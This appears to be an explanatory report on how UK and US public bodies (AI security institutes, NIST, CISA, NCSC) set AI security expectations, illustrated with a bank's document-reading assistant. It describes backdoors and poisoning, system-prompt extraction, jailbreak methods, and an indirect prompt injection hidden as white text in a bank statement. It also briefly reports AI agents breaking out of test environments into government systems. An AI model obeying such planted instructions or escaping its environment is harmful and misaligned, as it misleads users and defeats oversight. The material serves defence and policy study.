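# How the AI safety institutes, NIST and CISA set baseline expectations for AI security

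## Who the four bodies are and what they can require

AI security means protecting AI systems from attack and theft, and limiting the harm that attackers can do with them. It also means limiting the harm that an AI agent (a system that carries out multi-step tasks with little supervision) can do when it acts outside its instructions. In Britain and the United States, most of what governments have told companies about AI security comes from four public bodies: the UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI); the US Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI); the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), which includes CAISSI; and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA). Their publications form a baseline, the minimum set of practices that others expect of an organisation whether or not a law requires them.

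Interest in that minimum has grown with the number of incidents. In *Guardrails for growth* (2026), the House of Commons Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee listed recent incidents, including AI agents that had broken out of test environments and got into government systems.

AI safety is the broader idea of preventing harm from AI, whatever the cause. A chatbot that recommends the wrong dose of a medicine is a safety problem even if nobody has attacked it. If a thief copies a model's weights, the learned numbers that are enough to run it, the developer has a security problem even if the model behaves perfectly. An agent that leaves its test environment and breaks into a stranger's server is both a safety problem, because it has malfunctioned, and a security problem for the server's owner. President Biden's executive order of October 2023 kept the two ideas together, and its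 first principle is that AI "must be safe and secure". The British and American governments have since dropped "safety" from the names of their institutes, and the institutes have dropped some of their safety work.

### Two agencies and two institutes

NIST is by far the oldest of the four. Congress set it up in 1901, as the National Bureau of Standards, because American industry lacked reliable weights and measures. It now belongs to the Department of Commerce and has roughly 3,000 staff and a budget of more than $1 billion a year. NIST's topic page on AI, *Super intelligence* (2017), lists the agency's work as research, testing, guidelines and standards, and help with adopting good practice. NIST has no enforcement powers, so it cannot inspect a company, fine it or order it to change a product.

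Congress created CISA in November 2018 out of an existing directorate of the Department of Homeland Security, where it remains. CISA defends the networks of civilian federal agencies and advises the owners of critical infrastructure such as power grids and hospitals. Its 2025 budget of close to $3 billion is the largest of the four, though AI is a small part of what it does. Since 2023 it has said that AI is software, and that developers should build security in from the start, as with any other software.

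The British government launched its AI Safety Institute at the AI Safety Summit it hosted at Bletchley Park on 1 and 2 November 2023. The institute grew out of a taskforce on frontier AI, the most capable general-purpose models, which ministers had set up a few months earlier. During the summit, the US government announced its own AI Safety Institute within NIST, two days after Biden signed his executive order on AI. A handful of companies knew far more about the new models than any government did, and both governments wanted staff who could test the models themselves. Leading companies at the summit agreed in a statement to work with governments on testing models before release. No statute backed the agreement, and the institutes' access to models has depended on the companies' consent ever since.

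CAISI gets $10 million a year, about an eighth of UK AISI's budget, according to *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026), an Associated Press story published by ABC News. That would put UK AISI's budget at roughly $80 million.

### What changed besides the names

In February 2025 Peter Kyle, then the British technology secretary, renamed the AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute and narrowed its mandate. In 2023 ministers had wanted it to examine risks ranging from bias and misinformation to humanity losing control of AI. It would now focus on risks with security implications, such as help with chemical and biological weapons, cyber attacks, fraud and child sexual abuse. A new team would work with the Home Office on criminal misuse, and the government said the institute would not focus on bias or freedom of speech. The institute continued to test frontier models and to research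 whether people can keep control of advanced systems.

The institute has also changed department. In July 2026 the prime minister broke up the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology, which had housed it from the start. The Cabinet Office, which supports the prime minister, announced in *Machinery of Government changes* (2026) that it would take over responsibility for the institute. The move puts UK AISI closer to the centre of government but gives it no more legal power.

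The American institute lost political support before it was renamed. President Trump revoked Biden's order on taking office in January 2025 and, in a further order published in the Federal Register (2025), had officials review everything agencies had done under it. In late May, Axios' *AI Safety Institute to be renamed Center for AI Safety and Leadership* (2025) reported a draft announcement that gave the body largely the same responsibilities as before. In June Howard Lutnick, the commerce secretary, turned the institute into the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), dropping the word "safety" that the draft name had kept.

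In the US Department of Commerce's *Statement from U.S. Secretary of Commerce Howard Lutnick*, Lutnick complained that "censorship and regulations have been used under the guise of national security". Much of the work nevertheless continued, including guidelines and voluntary testing agreements with developers, and it stayed inside NIST. The new brief omitted some parts of the 2023 brief that had less to do with national security, such as standards for authenticating AI-generated content. Much of the new brief concerned competition with other countries.

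The current name, CAISSI, was in use by 12 October 2026, when Reuters' *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* (2026) described the centre as having a role in the testing of frontier models before deployment. Its own page, NIST's *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)*, sets it six tasks, which in plainer words are:

1. to write guidelines for measuring and improving the security of AI systems, and help industry develop voluntary standards;
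2. to make voluntary agreements with AI developers and evaluators, and lead unclassified evaluations of capabilities that may threaten national security, with a focus on "demonstrable risks" such as cyber attacks and biological or chemical weapons;
3. to assess what US and adversary systems can do, how widely foreign systems are in use, and how the international competition stands;
4. to look for vulnerabilities and malign foreign influence in adversaries' systems, including hidden backdoors;
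5. to develop evaluation methods and run evaluations with other parts of government, among them the defence, energy and homeland security departments and the intelligence agencies;
6. to represent US interests abroad against foreign regulation that Washington considers burdensome, and secure American dominance of international AI standards.

This is the June 2025 list almost word for word, with "AI" changed to "SI" and two mentions of NIST's Information Technology Laboratory changed to "NIST staff". The latest renaming therefore did not change the mandate. The first two items cover what CAISSI may ask of a developer, and both include the word "voluntary". The chain of command is less settled. Two former officials told the Associated Press that the centre's officials had instructions to report informally to a White House office.

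Another name at NIST lost the word "safety" in May 2026, when the AI Safety Consortium, an outside group that promotes AI guidelines and standards, became the Artificial Intelligence Consortium. The National (2026) reported that the consortium's goals now include AI innovation and adoption.

### "Super intelligence" in government documents

The "SI" in CAISSI comes from the White House's *Inaugurating The Era Of Super Intelligence* (2026), an executive order of 29 September that requires federal departments and agencies to write "Super Intelligence" and "SI" instead of "Artificial Intelligence" and "AI". The order reuses federal law's existing definition of artificial intelligence, which Giella (2026) quotes in *Trump's superintelligence rebrand causes confusion among federal agencies*: a machine-based system that makes predictions, recommendations or decisions to meet objectives set by people.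 This definition is broad enough to include spam filters, whereas in the industry superintelligence usually means a hypothetical system that outdoes the best human minds in nearly every field.

The order applies to websites, reports, policy documents and official correspondence. As the lawyer Jennifer Dickey pointed out in *AI by any other name?*, statutes keep the old term, and agencies need not rewrite existing regulations or contracts. The order also gave the president's science adviser 60 days to propose a legal definition of the new term.

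Anyone looking for a US document will find both "artificial intelligence" and "super intelligence" in use, often on the same page. Until 20 October 2026, NIST called its project to adapt its security controls to AI "Control Overlays for Securing AI Systems". The project page is now titled *SP 800-53 Control Overlays for Super Intelligence Systems*, but the concept paper it links to keeps the old title because NIST did not alter earlier publications. Giella found the same mixture on State Department and Energy Department pages. California's governor, Gavin Newsom, has ordered the state's agencies to keep using "artificial intelligence".

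### Who can compel whom

NIST cannot compel a company to do anything. Its documents become binding when someone else makes them so, as Congress has done for federal agencies with some of NIST's security standards, or as a customer does by writing one into a contract. CAISI cannot compel companies either, so a developer that declines to sign a testing agreement breaks no CAISI rule. The developer may still have reason to cooperate, because other parts of the government do have legal powers. One of them, the Bureau of Industry and Security, licenses exports. It belongs to the same department as CAISI, and Lutnick's 2025 statement names it as a unit that CAISI regularly works with.

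UK AISI has no statutory power to demand access to a model. In November 2026, the Commons committee described the institute's work as invaluable but dependent on cooperation, which cannot guarantee access before release, disclosure of incidents, or action when the institute and a company disagree about a model's safety. Two of the ten gaps it identified in the British framework are the lack of a power to obtain models and the lack of a power to halt a deployment. A statute might not solve the problem, since most of the leading developers have their headquarters in the United States or China, beyond British jurisdiction.

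The government did not plan such a statute for 2026. The King's Speech on 13 May, in which the monarch read out the bills that ministers want to pass in the coming session, included no AI bill, as Jones (2026) noted in *King's Speech signals diffuse UK digital policy agenda, but no AI bill*. The law firm Osborne Clarke, in its *Regulatory Outlook*, found no plan for further AI regulation among the 37 bills, but it did find one that would temporarily relax existing rules so that businesses could test innovative AI products. When AI regulation came up in Parliament three weeks later, a speaker from the party that founded the institute praised its work and opposed having a single AI regulator (Parallel Parliament, 2026).

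In October the Cabinet Office promised to explore changes to the Cyber Security and Resilience Bill and related rules to protect essential services from AI-related risks, including loss of control (*Britain steps up national defences against growing AI risks*, 2026). It also promised to look at how operators could report serious incidents and near misses. Neither step would create a right to test a model before release. For now, Kanishka Narayan, the AI minister, can only appeal to developers: "if you cannot adequately control the risks, do not release the system."

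CISA is the only one of the four that can give orders. The Federal Information Security Modernization Act of 2014 lets the Department of Homeland Security issue binding operational directives, which civilian federal agencies must obey, and CISA issues them on the department's behalf. A typical directive sets a deadline for fixing known weaknesses. The Congressional Research Service lists new directives for civilian federal systems among the tasks in Executive Order 14409, which Trump signed in June 2026.

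Such a directive affects a company only indirectly. In 2017 the department ordered agencies to remove the products of Kaspersky, a Russian antivirus firm, which lost its federal customers without receiving any order itself. CISA can only advise private firms on how to secure their own systems. It has a narrow subpoena power, but only to identify the owner of a vulnerable system so that it can warn them.

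Two agencies with ties to intelligence often sign guidance alongside these bodies. The UK National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), opened in 2016 as part of the signals intelligence agency GCHQ, is CISA's nearest British counterpart. It advises organisations and helps them through serious attacks, but it is not a regulator. NCSC and UK AISI are now working out how Britain should respond to incidents that involve AI agents. The US National Security Agency (NSA), part of the Department of Defense, collects foreign signals intelligence and protects military and classified networks. CISA's directives do not cover those networks, but the NSA can issue binding directives for them. The NSA's director also decides, after consulting CISA's director and others, which models fall under the voluntary testing framework in Executive Order 14409, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and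 Security*.

### Guidelines, standards, controls, evaluations and regulations

Whether a publication binds anyone depends in the first place on what kind of thing it is.

A guideline is advice that a public body issues on its own authority. NIST has drafted one on how to measure "uplift", which is roughly how much more a person can do with a model's help than without it. NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Evaluating SI-Driven Uplift* (2026) announced the draft in November. NIST is taking comments until 22 February 2027, and companies will not have to follow the final version.

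A consensus standard takes longer to write, because a committee of companies, experts and national delegations has to agree on the text. ISO/IEC 42001, which two international standards organisations published in 2023, sets out how an organisation should manage its AI systems. Following it is voluntary too, but outside auditors can certify a company against it, so customers can easily ask for that certification.

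A security control is a single safeguard that one person can put in place and another can check. NIST's general catalogue, Special Publication 800-53, contains more than a thousand controls and refinements of controls. One of them, "least privilege", limits each account to the access its user's work requires. At an AI developer, this could mean that only a few engineers can read the model weights.

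An evaluation is a structured test of what a model can do, or of how well its safeguards (refusals, filters, account checks) resist misuse. In April 2026 CAISI evaluated DeepSeek V4 Pro, a Chinese model whose weights anyone can download. A poor result may embarrass a developer or put off a buyer, but a model doesn't have to reach a pass mark before it goes on sale.

None of the four bodies has issued a regulation that tells AI companies how to secure their models. A regulation would have the force of law and usually a penalty for breaking it. The European Union has gone further with its AI Act, which allows fines of up to €35 million or 7% of a company's worldwide turnover, whichever is higher, for the most serious violations.

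| Body and parent | Main output on AI security | Audience | Legal force |
|---|---|---|---|
| UK AISI (Cabinet Office) | Model evaluations, research | Frontier developers, ministers | None; developers give access voluntarily |
| CAISSI (NIST) | Model evaluations, testing agreements, guidelines | Frontier developers, federal agencies | None of its own; agreements are voluntary |
| NIST (Department of Commerce) | Guidelines, catalogue of controls | Any organisation | Voluntary for companies; federal agencies must follow some standards |
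| CISA (Department of Homeland Security) | Guidance, binding operational directives | Infrastructure owners, software makers, civilian federal agencies | Guidance is voluntary; directives bind civilian federal agencies only |

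## Choosing security controls from NIST's documents

NIST's advice on securing AI systems is spread over half a dozen documents, some final and some barely begun. They are easiest to understand in order, starting with the AI Risk Management Framework, which helps an organisation decide which risks matter to it. A taxonomy of attacks then names the threats, and two further documents adapt NIST's general advice on software development and cybersecurity to AI. Finally, the control overlays, once NIST has written them, will select individual safeguards for AI from the SP 800-53 catalogue.

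Suppose a bank wants to give its staff an assistant built on a large language model. When an employee types a question, a search program finds relevant passages in the bank's internal documents and passes them to the model with the question. The model then writes an answer. Engineers call this retrieval-augmented generation. The documents include lending policies, personnel files, board papers and whatever loan applicants have sent in. Because much of this is confidential, the bank has downloaded an open-weight model (one whose weights anyone can copy) and runs it on its own servers. The assistant can answer questions, but it can't send emails or move money.

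### Deciding which risks matter

NIST published version 1.0 of its AI Risk Management Framework in January 2023, after Congress asked for a voluntary framework. It has four functions. Under "govern", an organisation sets its policies and decides who is responsible for an AI system. Under "map", it works out what the system is for, whom it affects and what could go wrong. Under "measure", it tests for those risks and tracks them. Under "manage", it decides what to do about them, which can include switching the system off.

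Together, the functions contain 72 outcomes, each describing a state the organisation should reach without prescribing how. For example, Measure 2.7 is the outcome that someone has evaluated the system's security and resilience and documented the result. A separate playbook suggests ways to achieve the outcomes. At the bank, governing might mean that a named executive has to approve each new collection of documents before the assistant can search it. Mapping should show that strangers wrote some of those documents.

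Ordinary cybersecurity guidance aims to keep information confidential, intact and available. In the framework, security and resilience make up only one of seven characteristics of trustworthy AI. A presentation by Vassilev, a NIST computer scientist, lists the other six: the system should be valid and reliable, safe, accountable and transparent, explainable, protective of privacy, and fair. The bank therefore has to ask whether the assistant misstates the lending rules even when nobody is attacking it. Some of the characteristics conflict. A full log of every question makes attacks easier to spot, but it lets managers see what their staff have been worrying about.

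In July 2024 NIST added a generative AI profile, AI 600-1, for systems that produce text, images or other content. It lists 12 risks that generative AI creates or makes worse, and more than 200 suggested actions. The risks that concern the bank are information security, confabulation (false statements made with confidence), data privacy, and faults in components from other companies. The profile's security advice is more specific than the framework's. For example, NIST suggests that testers try to trick the system with malicious prompts and try to extract the model. NIST wrote the profile because of Biden's 2023 executive order, and the profile remained in place after the order ended. In July 2025 the Trump administration's AI Action Plan called for revising the framework itself to remove references to misinformation, climate change and diversity, which would hardly affect its security outcomes.

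### Naming the attacks

Choosing a security control requires a specific description of the attack it should address. *Adversarial Machine Learning* (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025), a NIST taxonomy also known as AI 100-2, sorts attacks by the type of AI system, the stage of its life at which the attack happens, and the attacker's goal, access and knowledge. Its authors include staff of both AI institutes. It covers attacks that exploit the statistical way a model learns from data. Most vulnerabilities in ordinary software are coding mistakes that a patch can correct, but for many of these attacks there is no faulty code to fix.

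An attacker may want to make a system unavailable, make it give wrong results (an integrity violation), get private information, or make it help with something it should refuse (misuse). NIST's *Adversarial Machine Learning* report treats misuse as particular to generative AI. Predictive AI, such as a model that scores credit applications, has no refusals to bypass.

In evasion, the classic attack on predictive AI, the attacker alters an input so that a trained model misclassifies it. Image classifiers, for example, have labeled altered stop signs as speed limit signs. A thief could try something similar on a bank's fraud detector by adjusting the size and timing of payments until the model scores them as normal.

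Poisoning happens earlier, when an attacker tampers with the training data or the model itself. Some publishers distribute a dataset as a list of web addresses, and an attacker may be able to buy some of those domains and replace their content. This can create a backdoor, a word or phrase that makes the model misbehave whenever it appears. An attacker can also offer a ready-made model that contains a backdoor. Researchers have found backdoors that survive both a user's fine-tuning (further training for a particular job) and additional safety training.

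Privacy attacks extract information, such as whether a particular record was in the training data (membership inference), the training text itself, or a developer's instructions to the model. Using a small set of fixed requests, such as asking the model to repeat the whole conversation, researchers extracted more than 60% of such instructions for certain combinations of model and dataset. In a system like the bank's, the same technique can extract the full text of a document that the assistant was only supposed to summarise.

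Misuse often begins with a jailbreak, a prompt that gets the model to comply with a request it would otherwise refuse. People have jailbroken models by asking them to play an unscrupulous character, encoding the request, or translating it into a less common language. Jailbreaks are less of a risk for the bank than for the developer of a public chatbot, because the bank knows who its users are and can dismiss them.

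Sorting attackers by access reveals one the bank might have missed, the loan applicant. Applicants can't log in, but they have "resource control" because their papers end up among the documents the model reads. The bank's employees have "query access" because they can put questions to the model. Whoever built or altered the downloaded model had control of the model itself. The remaining kind of access, control of training data, would matter if the bank fine-tuned the model on its own files.

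Attackers' knowledge ranges from white-box, where they know the whole system including the weights, to black-box, where they know almost nothing about it. The bank chose an open-weight model to protect its documents, but an outsider who finds out which model it is can download a copy and practice attacks on it in private. A closed model would reduce this problem but not remove it, because some attacks developed on open models also work on closed ones.

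Every attack in the taxonomy has a number, so that other documents can refer to it. Indirect prompt injection, in which an attacker plants instructions in material that the model will read, is NISTAML.015. In June 2025 NIST added a note to the publication page for Vassilev and colleagues' report about an error on the page where the index of attacks begins, which it intends to correct in a later version. That version may come soon, as Hamin and four co-authors (2026) are taking comments on a new draft of *Adversarial Machine Learning* until 18 December 2026. According to a bulletin from NIST (2026), the draft concentrates on attacks on AI agents and has a separate index for them. The bank will need that index if it ever lets the assistant take actions as well as answer questions.

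### Securing the way a model is built

In July 2024, NIST finalized SP 800-218A, a profile of its Secure Software Development Framework. The framework covers practices such as controlling access to source code, reviewing code and responding to vulnerability reports. According to NIST's *COSAiS Use Cases*, the profile adds to these by identifying which parts of a model are critical for security and giving good practices for securing them.

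Developers should protect training data and model weights from theft and tampering much as they protect source code. They should also check data for signs of poisoning before training, record its source if known, and include hostile examples in training and testing. General guidance on secure software has little need to cover these steps, because a conventional program does not learn its behaviour from a dataset.

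The profile covers building a model and integrating it into other software, but not deploying or operating it. For the bank, it's therefore mainly a source of questions to ask the model's developer. If the bank fine-tunes the model on its own documents, though, it becomes a developer too. Models can memorise their training data, so the bank should guard the new weights as closely as the most sensitive document used in the fine-tuning.

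The draft AI 800-1, also written for developers, covers the misuse of very capable models and is more relevant to frontier AI companies than to a bank.

### Fitting AI into an existing security programme

Many banks already organise their cybersecurity programmes around NIST's Cybersecurity Framework. Version 2.0, from 2024, groups 106 outcomes under six functions: govern, identify, protect, detect, respond and recover. *Cybersecurity Framework Profile for Artificial Intelligence (Cyber AI Profile)* (Megas, Cuthill and colleagues, 2025) goes through these outcomes and proposes priorities for AI. American Banker's *Banks get new federal guidance on AI cyber risks* presented the profile as a complement to the risk frameworks banks already use.

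The profile has three focus areas. "Secure" covers protecting AI systems, their data and their supply chains, which for the bank includes protecting the assistant. "Defend" covers using AI in cyber defence, for example to sort real threats from the thousands of alerts a security team receives. "Thwart" covers withstanding attackers who use AI. Even a bank that has never bought an AI product needs this third area, because criminals can use a language model to write convincing emails to its staff.

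Megas and colleagues give the difficulty of predicting AI's behavior as a reason for treating it separately. Its vulnerabilities are also harder to find, diagnose and document than those of other computer systems. Some are inherent in the model or its training data, so a security team may never get a patch for them. The authors deliberately don't define AI, and their examples range from language models to search engines and older expert systems. A bank therefore can't exclude a system by arguing that it isn't really AI, but it also gets no guidance on which systems it can leave out.

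NIST published the profile as a preliminary draft on 16 December 2025 and took comments until 30 January 2026. It planned to publish a fuller public draft during 2026, but there was no sign of one by early December. The bank can still use the profile, because the outcomes come from the finished Cybersecurity Framework and only the advice about AI is provisional.

### From outcomes to controls

An outcome such as "access follows the principle of least privilege" doesn't specify what an engineer should configure. The controls in SP 800-53 are more detailed, but NIST wrote them for information systems in general. An overlay selects controls from SP 800-53 and adapts them to one kind of system. NIST decided to write overlays for AI because of feedback at a workshop on the Cyber AI Profile, according to its *Control Overlays for Securing AI Systems Concept Paper and Slack Channel*.

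NIST plans overlays for five use cases:

- generative AI, such as an assistant based on a language model;
- predictive AI, such as a program that screens job applicants;
- a single AI agent;
- several agents working together;
- the development of AI models.

Progress has been slow. NIST first hoped to issue a draft overlay for public comment early in the 2026 fiscal year, which began in October 2025. In January 2026 it instead produced an annotated outline for predictive AI and set a new target of June for the first full drafts. In October 2026 NIST's project page still listed only the August 2025 concept paper and the January outline. According to the outline, NIST plans to finish the whole series in 2027 if resources allow.

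The outline shows how the overlays will work. NIST (2026) starts from the attacks in AI 100-2 and matches each to controls that could prevent or limit it. It then identifies the controls that an organisation should already have under the moderate baseline, and tailors the selection to the use case. The moderate baseline is a standard set of nearly 300 controls and refinements for systems whose failure would do serious but not catastrophic harm. An organisation that hasn't implemented it can't rely on an overlay alone.

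NIST worked through 11 controls as examples and listed 48 more as candidates. Six of the 11 are outside the moderate baseline, so a well-run organisation may never have adopted them. One of these, SC-7(10), requires preventing exfiltration, which ordinarily means stopping someone from copying data out of a network. For AI, it also has to cover an attacker who learns about a model's training data by asking the model thousands of questions. Controls in the baseline also have a wider scope for AI. CM-4 requires organisations to analyse changes to a system before making them, and NIST warns that even a minor configuration change could significantly alter how a model behaves.

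Still, NIST has changed the controls themselves very little. It did not reword the requirement in any of the 11 controls, and RA-5, on vulnerability scanning, is the only one for which it proposed a value for a setting that the catalogue leaves open. Under that proposal, an organisation would scan when it deploys a system, after significant changes to the model or its data pipeline, and otherwise at intervals it chooses. The other additions are explanatory text. NIST also asked reviewers whether AI needs controls that SP 800-53 lacks.

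The bank's assistant is generative, but the outline is for predictive AI. Until NIST drafts an overlay for generative AI, the bank has to choose controls from the catalogue itself, using the outline as a model.

### Three threats to the bank's assistant

The table lists three threats, each with an attack number from AI 100-2, an outcome, a control and evidence. Two of the outcomes come from the Cybersecurity Framework (CSF) and one from the AI Risk Management Framework (AI RMF). SP 800-53A, NIST's companion guide to the catalogue, tells assessors to examine documents, interview staff and test the system.

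| Threat | Attack in AI 100-2 | Outcome | Control | Evidence to ask for |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| An employee gets the assistant to reveal a file that the employee may not open | Data extraction (NISTAML.038) | CSF PR.AA-05: access permissions follow least privilege | AC-6, Least Privilege | The search program's permissions; a test from a junior account; logs of the files behind each answer |
| The downloaded model contains a backdoor | Model poisoning (NISTAML.051) | CSF ID.RA-09: the organisation checks that software is authentic and intact before use | SR-4, Provenance | A record of source and version; a file fingerprint that matches the developer's; a history of later changes |
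| A loan applicant's document contains hidden instructions | Indirect prompt injection (NISTAML.015) | AI RMF Measure 2.7: the organisation evaluates and documents security | SI-10, Information Input Validation | Dated attack tests on the current model, with success rates; a list of what the model can reach |

Existing controls handle the first threat well if the bank applies them to the right account. The search program probably runs under its own account, which can read every document in order to index them. If the program doesn't check who is asking, a branch clerk can use that account's access to read the board papers. NIST's text on least privilege covers this, because it applies the control to services and AI agents as well as people. An assessor can test the control by logging in as the clerk, asking about a restricted paper, and checking what comes back. This is a better test than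 asking the model whether it would reveal the paper, because the search program should never have given the model that text.

For the backdoor, the bank compares the downloaded file's cryptographic fingerprint, or hash, with the one the developer published. A match shows that nobody altered the file on the way, but not that the developer's training data was clean, and the bank can't inspect that data if the developer hasn't released it. Scanning for conventional malware isn't enough either. Vassilev and colleagues note that finding a backdoor in a model takes new methods, such as studying its internal workings, and they describe these as proposed approaches. The bank should therefore record which part of this threat its controls cover and treat the rest as uncovered.

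### Why hidden instructions are hard to control

The third threat is the one existing controls cover poorly. For example, a loan applicant could use white text on a white background to hide an instruction in a bank statement. The instruction is for any AI system that reads the page to describe the applicant's debts as repaid. When a loan officer asks the assistant for a summary, the search program retrieves the statement, and the model may follow the hidden instruction.

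SI-10 requires an organisation to check that inputs are valid. A web form can do this by rejecting any account number that contains something other than digits. A similar check would not catch the applicant's instruction, because a language model accepts ordinary prose and the instruction is written in it. A stricter version of the control, SI-10(5), restricts inputs to trusted sources and approved formats. It would stop the attack, but it would also prevent the assistant from reading applicants' papers.

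For a related control, SI-3(8), NIST suggests looking for commands in the input the way programs detect SQL injection, an old attack in which someone types database commands into a form. Vassilev and colleagues make the same comparison, which fits because both flaws come from sending data and instructions through the same channel. Programmers largely solved SQL injection by sending the command and the data to the database separately. That remedy carries over less well to a language model, which takes in its instructions and the applicant's bank statement as one stream of text.

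None of the 11 controls that NIST worked out refers to indirect prompt injection, because the taxonomy lists the attack only under generative AI. SI-15, on filtering output, is among the further candidates. It requires a check that output is consistent with what the organisation expects. A filter can look for account numbers or suspicious links, but a false summary of a loan file contains neither. In this attack, the loan officer reads a false summary while every account keeps to its permissions and no data leaves the bank.

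The bank could add a second model to screen documents for hidden instructions. Vassilev and colleagues warn that such detectors can also be attacked and may fail in the same cases as the model they protect. Their more useful advice is to design the system on the assumption that the model will produce malicious output if malicious people can reach it. For the bank, that means keeping applicants' papers apart from personnel files, stripping out invisible text, and blocking links that could carry data away. A loan officer should also have to read the original statement before approving a loan. Most of these steps limit the damage from an attack rather than prevent it. They matter even more for a system that can take actions, because hidden instructions can lead to agent hijacking.

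The assessor should ask how many test documents the bank planted, how many fooled the assistant and when the test took place. A good result may not last, because attackers find new methods and the bank will replace the model. In June, NIST (2026) announced a mathematical proof about AI security that extends the logic of Kurt Gödel's incompleteness theorems. NIST presented the proof as support for continuous monitoring and updating, which would make a single certificate at launch weak evidence.

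### Whether these documents fix a minimum

Two banks using the same assistant could make different decisions about the same risk. One might decide that no applicant's document may reach the model. The other might find that one hidden instruction in 50 succeeds, judge this acceptable for a tool that saves its staff time, and record the decision. Both would have followed the AI Risk Management Framework, because one of its outcomes is that an organisation determines and documents its own risk tolerance. NIST says organisations may borrow "as many – or as few" suggestions from the framework's playbook and the overlays as apply to them. A critic could reasonably say that this does not amount to a baseline.

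Vassilev and colleagues make no recommendation on risk tolerance because it is "highly contextual and specific to applications and use cases". Megas and colleagues, for example, address uses as different as forecasting demand at a restaurant and balancing loads on a power grid, and a limit strict enough for the grid would be unreasonably strict for the restaurant. In the framework, NIST adds that tolerances change over time, that organisations differ in their priorities and resources, and that existing laws and sector rules on risk still apply.

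These are good reasons not to impose one number on everybody, but weaker reasons to set no limit for a narrow class of systems, such as assistants that read confidential files alongside documents from strangers. The framework comes closest to a limit in its guidance on unacceptable risks, such as imminent severe harm or catastrophe. When a system presents such a risk, development and deployment should stop safely until people can manage the risk. But each organisation judges whether its own system has reached that point.

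SP 800-53 is different because it comes with minimum sets of controls, called baselines. A federal agency rates the harm that a system's failure could cause and must start from the matching baseline, though it can tailor the controls and record why. A private bank can choose to adopt the same baseline. The minimum is strongest for the servers, accounts and networks around a model. AC-6 and SI-10 are in the moderate baseline, but SR-4 and SI-15 are in no baseline, and neither are several of the controls that NIST has singled out for AI.

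So the objection is right about the two frameworks and partly right about the controls. A finished overlay could help, since NIST says an overlay may be a fully specified set of controls. But under the same outline, organisations tailor and apply the controls as needed, so they would still have discretion. A regulator or a large customer could remove that discretion by requiring a specific overlay and filling in the settings that NIST leaves blank, such as how often to scan. Some American states take a milder approach, offering legal protection to companies that follow the AI Risk Management Framework.

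## Building and deploying AI systems to CISA and NCSC guidance

NIST leaves each organisation to decide how much risk it will accept. CISA and its British counterpart, the NCSC, give more direct instructions. They have worked with agencies from other countries to publish a series of guides for people who build or run AI systems, covering every stage from design to decommissioning.

The broadest guide is the UK NCSC's *Guidelines for secure AI system development*, which the NCSC and CISA released in November 2023 for providers of AI systems. The NSA's *Deploying AI Systems Securely* (2024) adds detail for organisations that run a system somebody else developed, and the NSA's *AI Data Security* (2025) covers the data a system learns from and works on. CISA's *Principles for the Secure Integration of Artificial Intelligence in Operational Technology* (2025) covers adding AI to the computers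 that control physical equipment such as pumps, turbines and traffic lights. These guides are voluntary. Separate guidance from May 2026 covers AI agents.

| Guide | Signatories | Main audience |
|---|---|---|
| UK NCSC, November 2023 | 23 agencies from 18 countries | Providers of AI systems |
| NSA, April 2024 | Seven agencies from the US, UK, Australia, Canada and New Zealand | Organisations that run AI systems developed elsewhere |
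| NSA, May 2025 | Six agencies from the US, UK, Australia and New Zealand | Organisations that use AI in their operations |
| CISA, December 2025 | Nine agencies from the US, UK, Australia, Canada, New Zealand, Germany and the Netherlands | Owners and operators of critical infrastructure |

The signatories of the 2023 guidelines include agencies from Chile, Israel, Japan, Nigeria, Singapore and South Korea. No Chinese agency signed, although China had signed the declaration at the Bletchley summit less than a month earlier. UK NCSC's *UK develops new global guidelines for AI security* presented the guidelines as building on the summit. CISA (2023) described them as a complement to AI companies' voluntary commitments to the White House.

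Seventeen outside organisations contributed, including Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Microsoft, OpenAI and the research institute RAND. The acknowledgements list only their names, so a reader can't tell whether any company persuaded the agencies to soften a demand. BP and several technology firms, including Darktrace and Palo Alto Networks, helped with the industrial principles. Such firms know the problems first-hand, but some would have to follow the guidance themselves and others could sell products or services for meeting it.

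### Secure by design

The guidelines apply the principle of "secure by design", which CISA, the NCSC and other agencies set out for all software in 2023. Under this principle, suppliers should be responsible for security, because customers can rarely see how a product works inside. For example, a manufacturer can give each home router its own random password. If every router ships with the password "admin", millions of customers have to know to change it, and many never will.

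The NCSC wants AI providers to reduce risks themselves where they can and to make the safest setting the default. If a risk remains, providers should tell customers what they are accepting and how to use the product securely. They should also give customers high-quality audit logs at no extra charge. In 2023, detailed logs that the State Department had paid extra for helped it discover hackers in its Microsoft email accounts. Microsoft then made more of these logs free.

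*CISA, UK NCSC, and 17 Other Countries Issue Landmark Joint Guidelines* (2023), by the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine, highlights the reason for the principle, which is that users seldom have the visibility or expertise to judge the risks of the systems they use. This is true of the bank in the previous section, which can't inspect the data behind its downloaded model, and its loan officers know even less. But the NCSC considers any body that develops an AI system and puts it into service under its own name to be a provider. The bank probably qualifies, and if so it owes its loan officers the same care that it expects from the model's developer.

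Secure by design fits open-weight models less well. The NCSC asks for automatic updates by default in every product, but a developer can't update a file a bank has already downloaded, and may not know the bank has it. The developer can publish a corrected version and a warning, but the bank has to notice them.

Suppliers also have little reason to accept the burden unless someone makes them, so the agencies' later guides rely heavily on customers to do so. The NSA tells organisations to require a threat model (an account of who might attack the system and how) from the system's main developer. CISA urges infrastructure owners to "demand transparency" from equipment vendors and to negotiate it into contracts. A national power company might secure such terms, but a small water utility that buys its pump controllers from a multinational probably won't.

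### Design and development

At the design stage, the NCSC wants organisations to confirm first that AI suits the task. They should then work out what would happen to users, the organisation and wider society if an attacker compromised part of the system or it behaved unexpectedly. System owners and senior leaders need to understand these threats. Organisations should also consider which model to use at this stage, because a simpler model can be easier to explain and audit than a large one. The bank might decide that ordinary search is good enough for personnel files, which would then never pass through a language model.

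Design mistakes are hard to see at the time and tend to show up later, as an expensive rebuild or an assistant with far more access than its job requires. For earlier evidence, an assessor can ask for the written threat model, check its date, and see whether it covers documents from untrusted sources.

During development, the provider should hold suppliers of models and data to the standards it applies to other software, and be ready to switch to an alternative for any critical system. It should protect its prompts, logs and test reports as well as the model, since an attacker could use a report on the model's unsafe abilities. It should also record where the training data came from, what the model is for and how it might fail. Without these records, it may be unable to tell whether the model was trained on a dataset later reported as poisoned.

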